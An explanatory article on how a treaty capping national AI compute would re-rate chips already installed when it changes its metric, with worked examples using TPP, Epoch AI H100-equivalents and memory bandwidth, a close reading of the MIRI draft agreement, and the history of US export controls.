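# Re-rating installed AI chips when a compute treaty changes its metric

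## What does it mean to re-rate AI chips that are already installed?

Re-rating an AI chip means changing how much that type of chip counts toward a legal limit on computing power, without altering the chip itself. The issue would arise under a treaty that capped the computing power each country may hold for AI. Countries own many types of chip, of very different strength, so the treaty would need a table with a value for each type. As chips and their uses change, the treaty's members will eventually want to revise the table. By then millions of chips will be running in data centres under the old values, and the members will have to decide how much those chips count from then on.

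### Why proposals limit computing power

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer users' questions, is called inference. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times, which AI chips do far faster than a laptop's main processor.

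People who want to slow or supervise the most advanced AI have focused on computing power ("compute"), partly because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and partly because governments can monitor it more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a memory stick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that inspectors could verify limits on the use of AI chips because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them. The supply chain is also narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth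 memory used with them, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the chips.

A treaty limit can apply to a training run, a cluster of chips or all the chips a country owns, and chip ratings matter more for some of these than for others.

The size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Which chips did the work makes little difference to these limits, because an operation counts the same on a fast chip as on a slow one.

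A cluster limit caps how much hardware can be in one place. Under the same draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At their theoretical top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. To apply this limit to other chips, someone must first work out how many of them equal one H100.

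Re-rating matters most when a treaty caps a country's whole stock of AI chips. Such a cap counts every chip in the country, whatever its use, so the conversion has to work for a large and mixed collection built up over many years.

### Metrics, ratings and the rated stock

A treaty's metric is the quantity used to compare chips. It could be peak operations per second, or a formula that also includes memory and the speed of the links between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten mention several measures that negotiators could use for a threshold, including total operations, operations per second and total processing performance.

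Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure in US export controls. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824.

TPP multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because chips can run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a metric that counted raw operations would rate it about twice as high in 8-bit mode. Its TPP is about the same in both modes because the doubled speed is multiplied by half the bit length.

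A chip's rating is the number of treaty units that one chip of its type counts for under the metric in force. If the metric is TPP, the H100's rating is 15,824. The exchange rate between two types of chip is the ratio of their ratings. It is often convenient to express other chips in H100-equivalents, but the number of H100-equivalents a chip counts for depends on the metric.

Nvidia's H200 shows how a chip's rating can depend on the metric. It has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so under TPP one H200 counts as exactly one H100. But its memory delivers data about 1.4 times as fast (4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35), and memory speed often limits how fast the chip can run inference. One H200 would count as 1.4 H100s under a metric based only on memory speed, and about 1.2 under a formula that weights arithmetic and memory equally. All three ratings are valid, but they measure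 different things about the chip. As inference takes up a larger share of the work, members may well come to prefer a different metric from the one they started with. Analysts are already building measures for inference, including Epoch AI's new inference index.

The rated stock, S, is what the treaty would compare with a country's cap:

S = Σ nᵢ × rᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of chips of type i that the country holds and rᵢ is the rating of that type. One multiplies each count by its rating and adds up the results. The cap is the largest rated stock the country may hold, and headroom is the cap minus the rated stock. Negative headroom means that the country is over its cap.

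### Three ways the total can change

Suppose a country holds 100,000 H100s and 100,000 H200s, each chip rated 1, under a cap of 210,000. Its rated stock is 200,000, which leaves headroom of 10,000. Each case in the table starts from that position and changes one thing.

| Event | What changes | Rated stock | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country installs 5,000 more H100s | the number of chips it holds | 205,000 | 5,000 |
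| Inspectors find 4,000 H100s missing from the register | the recorded number | 204,000 | 6,000 |
| Members raise the H200's rating from 1 to 1.2 | the rating | 220,000 | −10,000 |

Only the last of these is a re-rating. With the new H100s, the country chose to use some of its headroom, and it would have been responsible if it had gone over the cap. Retiring chips is also a choice, but it frees headroom. The inspectors' discovery corrects a mistake, or possibly exposes a lie, about chips that should have been in the total from the start. With the H200s, the country has the same chips as before and reported them truthfully, but it is now 10,000 units over the cap.

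The re-rating ratio is the new rated stock divided by the old one, with the chips held constant. Here it is 220,000 / 200,000 = 1.1. A neighbour that owned only H100s would have a ratio of exactly 1. So a revision that looks like a technical improvement also shifts headroom between countries, depending on which chips they bought.

A country's position under the treaty changes if the exchange rates between chips change, or if ratings change while the caps stay the same. Restating the example in TPP would change only the unit. Members would multiply every rating and cap by 15,824, and every country would stand exactly where it did before.

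In practice the three events will be harder to tell apart than in the table. Corrections to the count could be large in the early years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to a particular company, and it attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. If engineers discover that a manufacturer's data sheet understated a chip's speed, the rating goes up although the metric hasn't changed. That could count as correcting an error or as a re-rating, and the treaty would have to specify which, because members may be less forgiving about errors than about changes of method.

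### What members could do with the installed chips

Members have four main options. Under grandfathering, chips installed before a cut-off date keep their old rating. Under a full recount, every chip switches to its new rating on a set date. A transition period moves installed chips to the new ratings gradually or after a delay. Relief might give a country extra time or a temporary allowance if the revision alone has pushed it over its cap.

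These options can be combined. For example, members could adopt a full recount with a three-year transition and relief for the worst-hit country. They could also change the caps along with the ratings, so that the revision does not by itself tighten or loosen the caps. This is called cap rescaling.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No treaty caps any country's computing power, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. They treat the participation of the United States and China as essential, but the two countries have only talked so far.

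Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office,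 warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Kratsios presumably had measures like a national cap on chips in mind.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest plans, including shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

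Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes still open between the US and China. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, Bessent said in the AsiaOne report, and few Chinese orders for it have come in. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

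### Is there a unit to agree on?

Some people think that limits of this kind fail before anyone needs to revise them, because there is nothing to count. A week before the May summit, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay that welcomes talks but opposes any binding agreement. It draws a contrast with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by tonnage, and argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage." According to the essay, counting a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) doesn't measure what the model can do, and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks just like one that doesn't.

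Both observations may be right, but they concern models and research. A cap on computing power applies to chips, which are made in a handful of factories and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. Tonnage didn't measure what a battleship could do either, since two ships of equal displacement could differ in guns, armour and speed. The negotiators of 1922 even had to invent their own version of it, "standard displacement", which included everything a ship needed for sea except its fuel and reserve feed water. This was usable because all five governments accepted the definition and could check a ship against it. TPP, or a successor, could serve in the same way without being a true measure of AI capability.

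R Street's two examples of failure fit this reply fairly well, because neither treaty broke down over its unit of account. Japan withdrew from the naval treaty system in 1934 and then built warships without regard to its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons outright, and then secretly ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

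The "checkable" condition is still hard to meet. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. No chip metric can close the gap between compute and capability either, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same number of operations each year, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge about their own thresholds. A good unit also would not stop a country from leaving a treaty, as Japan did.

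## How far can a new metric move a country's total?

Even if members agree on a unit, changing how they measure it can produce very different totals. Published chip specifications are enough to estimate the effect roughly. Switching between metrics that analysts already use can leave one type of chip's rating unchanged while raising another's eightfold, and it can change the total for a large mixed stock by about a third.

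### How Epoch AI counts in H100s

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, publishes the most detailed public estimates of the world's AI chips and states them in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch uses "dense" speeds, which exclude the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

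The same method gives much lower ratings to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists the number of chips sold and their H100-equivalents. Dividing the H100-equivalents by the number of chips gives 0.93 for Google's TPU v6e, 0.77 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, 0.35 for the older Ascend 910B and 0.15 for Nvidia's H20.

Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that developers now use them widely for inference and that major labs also use them for training. It calls operations per second the most useful metric but an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specifications. It also argues that number format usually has little effect on the ratios between chips.

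Most chips perform twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit operations, but Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many (13,500 trillion versus 4,500 trillion). TPP takes the highest result among the formats a chip supports, so the B300's TPP is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's. By 8-bit operations, the B300 is equivalent to only 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI has used both conversions. In a 2026 report on Huawei, it used TPP to estimate that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million. Since the meaning of "H100-equivalent" can vary even within one organisation, a treaty that used the term would need to define it.

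### The world stock and who holds it

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, published January 2026) reports Epoch data showing that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. The stock must be far larger by now, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

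Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, so corrections to the counts could easily be larger than the effect of a new metric.

A new metric is unlikely to change which country has the largest total. If China's total doubled and everyone else's stayed the same, its share of the world total would rise from 10% to about 18%. But a cap limits each country's own total, so a country that has used 90% of its cap would exceed it if its total rose by an eighth, whatever its rank.

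### What operations per second leave out

Inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and a metric based on arithmetic measures neither. A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip must read through the model's parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second. Each token requires one full read, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. Each token also requires about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The H100's arithmetic units could do that about 14,000 times a second, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time if the chip served only this user.

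Operators avoid much of this by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But the chip must also store and read a separate KV cache for each user, which holds working data from the conversation so far and grows as the conversation gets longer. The model in this example would nearly fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so a larger model or more users would mean spreading the work over several chips. Those chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow links between them can delay the whole computation.

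A chip can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together, so reading the prompt, a stage called prefill, depends much more on arithmetic than generating the reply does. Huawei now sells separate chips for the two stages. According to Epoch's report on Huawei, the Ascend 950PR, designed for prefill, has the same computing silicon as the 950DT, but its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

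In November 2026, Epoch responded to this problem with the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and inter-chip communication as well as operations per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch built the index because inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests.

The index changes the growth figures considerably. Li applied it to Epoch's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for agentic inference, in which AI agents work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

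Those two figures also allow a rough comparison of new and old chips on the index. If we count the stock at the start of the year as 1 on both measures and ignore the few chips that operators retired, the chips added during the year contributed 1.6 in 8-bit operations and 3.6 on the index. So for each unit of 8-bit computing power, the new chips had on average 3.6 / 1.6 = 2.25 times as much agentic inference capacity as the older stock. If a treaty switched from 8-bit operations to an index like this one, the rating of a typical chip from the past year would more than double relative to that of a typical older chip.

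### Eight chips under five metrics

The table rates eight chips under several metrics, with the H100 set to 1 in each. The last column is the simple average of the 8-bit and memory ratings. It is an example of a mixed formula, not Epoch's index, which also includes the links between chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations | 8-bit operations | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Average of 8-bit and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
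| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 3.41 | 2.39 | 2.33 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.85 |

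All of these are ratios of specifications on paper. The 16-bit ratings for the Ascends assume that 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the 8-bit speed, as it does on most chips.

Switching between 16-bit and 8-bit operations changes almost nothing, according to Epoch. Switching from either to memory bandwidth affects some chips much more than others. The ratings of the B300 and the TPUv7 barely change, because their designers increased arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth together. The TPU v6e loses almost half its rating. The 950DT's rating more than doubles, while that of the 950PR, which has the same computing silicon, falls slightly.

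The H20's rating changes the most. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with American export thresholds, as the Washington think tank IFP notes. Those thresholds limited arithmetic, so Nvidia cut the arithmetic and kept the memory fast. Epoch's sales data show about 963,000 H20s sold in 2024, which count as only 144,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations but 1.15 million by memory bandwidth. Chip designers would presumably respond to a treaty's metric in the same way, by building chips that are strong in whatever the metric doesn't count. If so, members would need to revise the metric fairly often, and each revision would most affect the ratings of chips designed around the old one.

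### Which metric favours whose fleet?

Under a cap, a country can own more chips if each is rated lower. Governments that promote their chips' performance at product launches would therefore have reason to play it down in treaty negotiations.

By that logic, China should prefer a metric based on arithmetic to one based on memory bandwidth. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. A fleet of these chips would count as about 870,000 H100-equivalents if rated by 8-bit operations and about 1.15 million, or 32% more, if rated by memory bandwidth (assuming that every 950DT has the full 4 terabytes per second). A fleet of B300s would gain only 5% from the same switch. The switch would also raise the rating of China's H20s, increasing its total further.

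Moving from 8-bit operations to TPP has the opposite effect. It raises the B300's rating by half and leaves the rating of every Ascend in the table unchanged. Since Americans own most B300s, most of the increase would be in the United States' total.

The result is harder to predict if the metric also counts the links between chips. An H100 normally shares its fastest links with seven others. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips in this way, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 to make up for weaker individual chips. A metric that gave a lot of credit for large groups could raise the ratings of both countries' newest equipment. The same chip would also need one rating in an eight-chip server and another in a 72-chip rack, so rebuilding a server room could change a country's total even if the country bought nothing.

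Members could test the chips instead of relying on specifications, which would give more realistic but much less stable results. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that chips in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks achieved up to 65 times the inference performance of H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, although their specified 8-bit arithmetic performance is less than three times as high. The 65-fold figure comes from the most favourable setting and would be an absurd rating for general use, but it shows how much results depend on test conditions. The Ascend 910C did worse in testing than its specifications suggest. The Chinese lab DeepSeek found that it delivered 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, while its specifications suggest 77% for arithmetic and 96% for memory.

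Software probably explains much of the Ascend's shortfall. Epoch describes Huawei's software as far less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek thought engineers could get more out of the 910C by optimising code by hand. A rating based on tests would therefore rise whenever Huawei's programmers improved the software, and China would lose headroom as a result. Specifications have the advantage of not changing after the chip leaves the factory.

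The right metric depends on what the members want to limit. If they are mainly worried about the training of ever larger models, arithmetic speed is a reasonable starting point, although the links between chips matter too. If they are worried about how many AI agents a country can run at once, the metric has to include memory, and an H20 then rates as a powerful chip. The members might well start with the first worry and later move to the second.

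### The re-rating ratio

A country's re-rating ratio, R, can be calculated from two things: how much each type of chip changes, and how much of the old total it accounted for. With r′ᵢ as the new rating of chip type i and the other symbols as before,

R = Σ nᵢ r′ᵢ / Σ nᵢ rᵢ

Each term on top can be written as nᵢ rᵢ × (r′ᵢ / rᵢ). Dividing by the old total S gives

R = Σ wᵢ × (r′ᵢ / rᵢ), where wᵢ = nᵢ rᵢ / S.

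So R is an average of the changes in the individual ratings, weighted by shares of the old rated stock. It always lies between the smallest and the largest individual change. Countries with different mixes of chips generally get different ratios because their weights differ.

The weights are easy to get wrong because they are shares of the rated stock, not of the number of chips. Suppose a country has a million H100s and a million H20s. Its total is 1.15 million H100-equivalents when rated by 8-bit operations, and the H20s make up 13% of that. Switching to memory bandwidth multiplies the H20s' rating by about eight and raises the total to 2.19 million, 1.9 times the old figure. The formula fails for chips that the old metric didn't count at all, because it would divide by zero, so members would have to add those chips separately.

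R also depends on which chip members use as the reference. The ratings above keep the H100 at 1. If members kept the B300's rating fixed instead when they switched to memory bandwidth, every new rating would be about 5% lower. The Huawei fleet's ratio would fall from 1.32 to 1.26 and the B300 fleet's from 1.05 to 1, so the Huawei fleet's would still be 26% higher. The choice of reference chip therefore can't change how countries fare relative to each other, but if the caps are fixed, it can affect whether a country exceeds its limit. Members could adjust the caps to offset this overall shift.

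The same formula gives a rough idea of the effect Epoch's index might have. Suppose that chips from the past year make up 80% of one country's 8-bit total and 30% of another's. If the older chips keep their ratings and the newer ones are multiplied by the average of 2.25, the first country's ratio is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2.0 and the second's is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.25 = 1.4. This time the total rises more for the country with the more modern fleet, which is more likely to be the United States because Washington does not let China buy Nvidia's newest chips. Memory bandwidth and an index of the whole system are both meant to capture inference, but they could well shift headroom in opposite directions between the same two countries.

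### Two countries pushed over their caps

The following example uses two countries and invented numbers, though the ratings are of the same order as those of real chips. Country A has 4.0 million chips rated 1.0 and 2.4 million newer ones rated 2.5, under a cap of 11.0 million units. Country B has 5.0 million domestic chips rated 0.6 and 1.0 million imported chips rated 1.0, under a cap of 4.5 million units. Members then adopt a metric that gives more weight to memory and links. The rating of A's newer chips rises from 2.5 to 3.0, and that of B's domestic chips rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Chips rated 1.0 stay at 1.0.

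| Holding | Chips | Old rating | New rating | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, older chips | 4.0m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0m | 4.0m |
| A, newer chips | 2.4m | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.0m | 7.2m |
| **Country A** | 6.4m | | | **10.0m** | **11.2m** |
| B, domestic chips | 5.0m | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0m | 4.0m |
| B, imported chips | 1.0m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0m | 1.0m |
| **Country B** | 6.0m | | | **4.0m** | **5.0m** |

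A's re-rating ratio is 11.2 / 10.0 = 1.12. The weighted average gives the same result, because 60% of A's old total rose by a fifth and the other 40% didn't change. B's ratio is 5.0 / 4.0 = 1.25, because three quarters of its old total rose by a third.

Before the revision, A was 1.0 million units under its cap and B was 0.5 million under. Now A is 0.2 million over and B is 0.5 million over, though neither has added a chip. A's excess is just under 2% of its cap, which it might absorb by retiring some old hardware a little early. B's excess is 11% of its cap and comes almost entirely from domestic chips, which B may have built because it couldn't rely on imports.

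A revision alone puts a country over its cap when R exceeds the cap divided by the old rated stock. That limit is 11.0 / 10.0 = 1.10 for A and 4.5 / 4.0 = 1.125 for B. B had slightly more room in proportion to its stock than A did, but it ended up further over its cap because of the chips it owned.

An increase of 12% or 25% matters more to a country near its cap than to an uncapped one. If an uncapped country's capacity grew at the rate the world's 8-bit capacity did over the past year, it would add 12% in about six weeks and 25% in about twelve. A country near its cap has given up that kind of growth, and it will have planned its purchases around the headroom that the old ratings gave it.

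## What do draft treaties and chip export rules say about hardware already in place?

No treaty text yet deals directly with re-rated chips. The closest, the MIRI draft agreement of November 2025, rates chips by TPP and allows later changes to the definitions, but it has no transition rule for hardware that such a change brings under the limits. American export rules also use TPP, and the US government has already changed the metric in those rules once while the affected chips were running in Chinese data centres. The export rules mostly avoid the problem because they apply when someone sells or moves a chip, not while it stays installed.

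### How the MIRI draft counts a cluster

Scher and colleagues define their H100-equivalent by the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Their draft treaty allows up to 16 H100-equivalents to share a site or a fast network outside monitored facilities. It calls any larger set a "covered chip cluster", and each country must declare the facilities that hold its covered clusters. Smaller sets can stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them or uses them for prohibited training.

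The drafters chose arithmetic speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), as the main metric because they think it matters more for training than memory does. But a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, is also covered, whatever its TPP. This rule is meant to stop developers from spreading an illegal training run across many small sites.

The memory test greatly reduces the number of some chips that an owner could keep outside the monitored facilities. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep 16 H100s but only nine H200s. An owner could keep 106 H20s by TPP alone, but only 13 under the memory test, because each has 96 gigabytes.

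The draft lets the agreement's governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but it doesn't cap a country's total stock. A revision would therefore change which clusters need monitoring but could not push a country over a national cap. It still raises the same question about hardware bought under the old rules.

### Who could change the definitions

Under the draft treaty, a technical body headed by a Director-General would propose changes to the treaty's definitions. This body would answer to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and either country could veto a change. Other countries could recommend amendments, and the Council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote. China could therefore block a new metric that hit Chinese chips hardest, while a smaller country in the same position could object but not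 block it.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can also act alone and immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and the veto applies here too.

The emergency power extends to the size of a covered cluster, but the draft doesn't list the definition of an H100-equivalent among the things that power can change. Read literally, the draft would let the Director-General halve the cluster limit immediately but require the ordinary procedure to replace TPP with another metric. This distinction is odd, because doubling every chip's rating would cover exactly the same clusters as halving the limit.

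### Lowering the limit from 16 to 8

Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall, for example from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. To keep the same margin of safety, the limit would have to shrink at the same rate, and halving it would make up for only about seven and a half months of progress. The draft would ban most of the research behind this progress, so the real pace might be much slower. But if some of that research continued despite the ban, members could have to lower the limit repeatedly.

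Halving the limit would double the time the largest unmonitored cluster needs for a given training run, to about two weeks for 10^22 operations and four years for 10^24.

H100s usually come in servers of eight. A single server would be exactly at the new limit and would stay uncovered, because the draft covers only clusters that exceed the limit. Two servers together, which were exactly at the old limit, would become covered. So would a server with eight H200s. It has the same TPP as eight H100s, but the memory limit would also fall, to 640 gigabytes, and the server has 1,128.

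If members lowered the limit in the agreement's third year to cover a university laboratory's cluster of 12 H100s, the laboratory's government would be in breach on the day the new limit took effect. Article V gives each country 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and that period would already have ended. Only the general duty to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility would still apply, and it has no grace period.

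The laboratory couldn't return to compliance that day either, because a country must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and the technical body must approve the move. It couldn't split its chips into two groups of six, because Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to get it under the limit. It might ask to have its building declared as a facility, but the drafters want clusters this small moved into a manageable number of secure sites. In the meantime, it might have to switch the chips off, because Article VII requires this wherever the technical body can't adequately verify how hardware is being used.

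If the Director-General made an emergency change lowering the limit on day 0, the laboratory could move its chips on day 14 at the earliest. The change would lapse on day 30 unless the Council had approved it, and the laboratory could then presumably move the chips back after another 14 days' notice. Countries have to update their registers of clusters only every 90 days, so both moves could happen between two updates.

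None of the draft's other articles supplies a transition rule:

- Article XI gives a country accused of a breach five days to explain itself, but no extra time to comply.
- Article XIII provides for tests of new AI models, which could lead the technical body to propose a revision.
- Article XIV sets out how to amend the agreement, and requires the Council to circulate each proposed amendment with an explanation of its expected effects. That might at least draw attention to clusters like the laboratory's. But a change to the cluster limit is a technical change, so the requirement wouldn't apply.

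The drafters provided for what existed before the agreement. For example, people could keep using AI models trained earlier, but any further training run on them would have to stay below 10^23 operations. The drafters included no similar provision for later revisions.

The gap looks like an oversight, and one sentence could fill most of it by starting the 120 days on the date a cluster first becomes covered. Even then, 120 days might not be enough. The drafters' timetable, in an appendix, allows two years to find all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, because small clusters are hard to find. Those between 8 and 16 would presumably be harder. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave many details to annexes, so it would be unfair to read the draft as a finished treaty. But if negotiators copied it as it stands, the new limit would apply in full from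 the first day.

### When a tenth of a percent matters

Rounding can affect whether a cluster is covered. The web version of the MIRI draft lists the H100's speed as 990 trillion operations per second, while the paper lists 989 trillion. The higher figure raises the TPP of 16 H100s by 0.1%, from 253,184 to 253,440. A cluster with a TPP of 253,300 would need monitoring under the paper's figure but not under the web version's.

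An inspector could conclude that a cluster of 16 ordinary H100s exceeds the draft's limit, even though the draft defines that limit as 16 H100s. The draft puts the chip's TPP at 15,824, but calculating it from the chip's 8-bit speed gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Sixteen chips then total 253,312, which is 128 units, or 0.05%, over the limit.

Owners who want to avoid inspections have a strong incentive to buy right up to the limit, and 16 H100s, or two full servers, is a natural cluster size. A revision as small as 0.05% could therefore put many clusters over the limit at once. Negotiators could reduce the risk by fixing one official rating for each chip and specifying how to round it.

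### What happened when the US changed its metric

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first export controls on AI chips in October 2022. They applied to a chip only if it had both arithmetic performance of at least 4,800, on a scale equivalent to TPP, and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These had the same arithmetic speed as its A100 and H100 but slower links, so companies could export them without a licence.

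A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* removed the test for interconnect bandwidth. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did some less powerful chips with high performance per unit of area. The A800's TPP is 4,992 and the H800's is about the same as the H100's. The new metric therefore restricted both chips without any modification to their hardware.

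The A800s and H800s already in China stayed there, and their owners kept using them. In December 2024, more than a year after the revision, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. But the controls also cover transfers within China, so under the new rule an owner would need a licence to sell its H800s to another Chinese company. American export controls typically have a "savings clause" that lets shipments already on their way go ahead under the old terms, but a clause covering chips that have already arrived is mostly unnecessary.

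### Quotas on exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, came closer to a national cap. It would have given most countries outside a group of close American allies a quota measured in TPP. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a government could double it by giving Washington certain assurances. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

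These quotas limited how much computing power companies could export to a country during a given period, not how much the country could own. Chips that arrived earlier didn't count, and neither did chips the country made itself.

A change of metric during the period would have raised a small version of the re-rating problem. The same rule let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under a simpler procedure. Suppose a buyer had received 1,000 H100s by June, and the bureau then adopted a metric that raised the H100's rating by half. If the bureau kept the old rating for the June delivery, the buyer would have 11.1 million TPP left for the year. If it recounted the delivery under the new metric, the buyer would have 3.2 million left. Either way, the buyer would keep all 1,000 chips, and the allowance would reset in January.

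A US rule from January 2026 sets a quantity limit without using ratings. Companies can apply for licences to sell certain chips to China, provided that shipments of each product to China and Macau are no more than half of that product's shipments to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia ships a million H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A new metric could still change which products are eligible, but it wouldn't change that number, which is calculated only from H200 shipments. A national cap can't work this way because it has to add up different kinds of chips.

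### Why a cap cannot leave old chips alone

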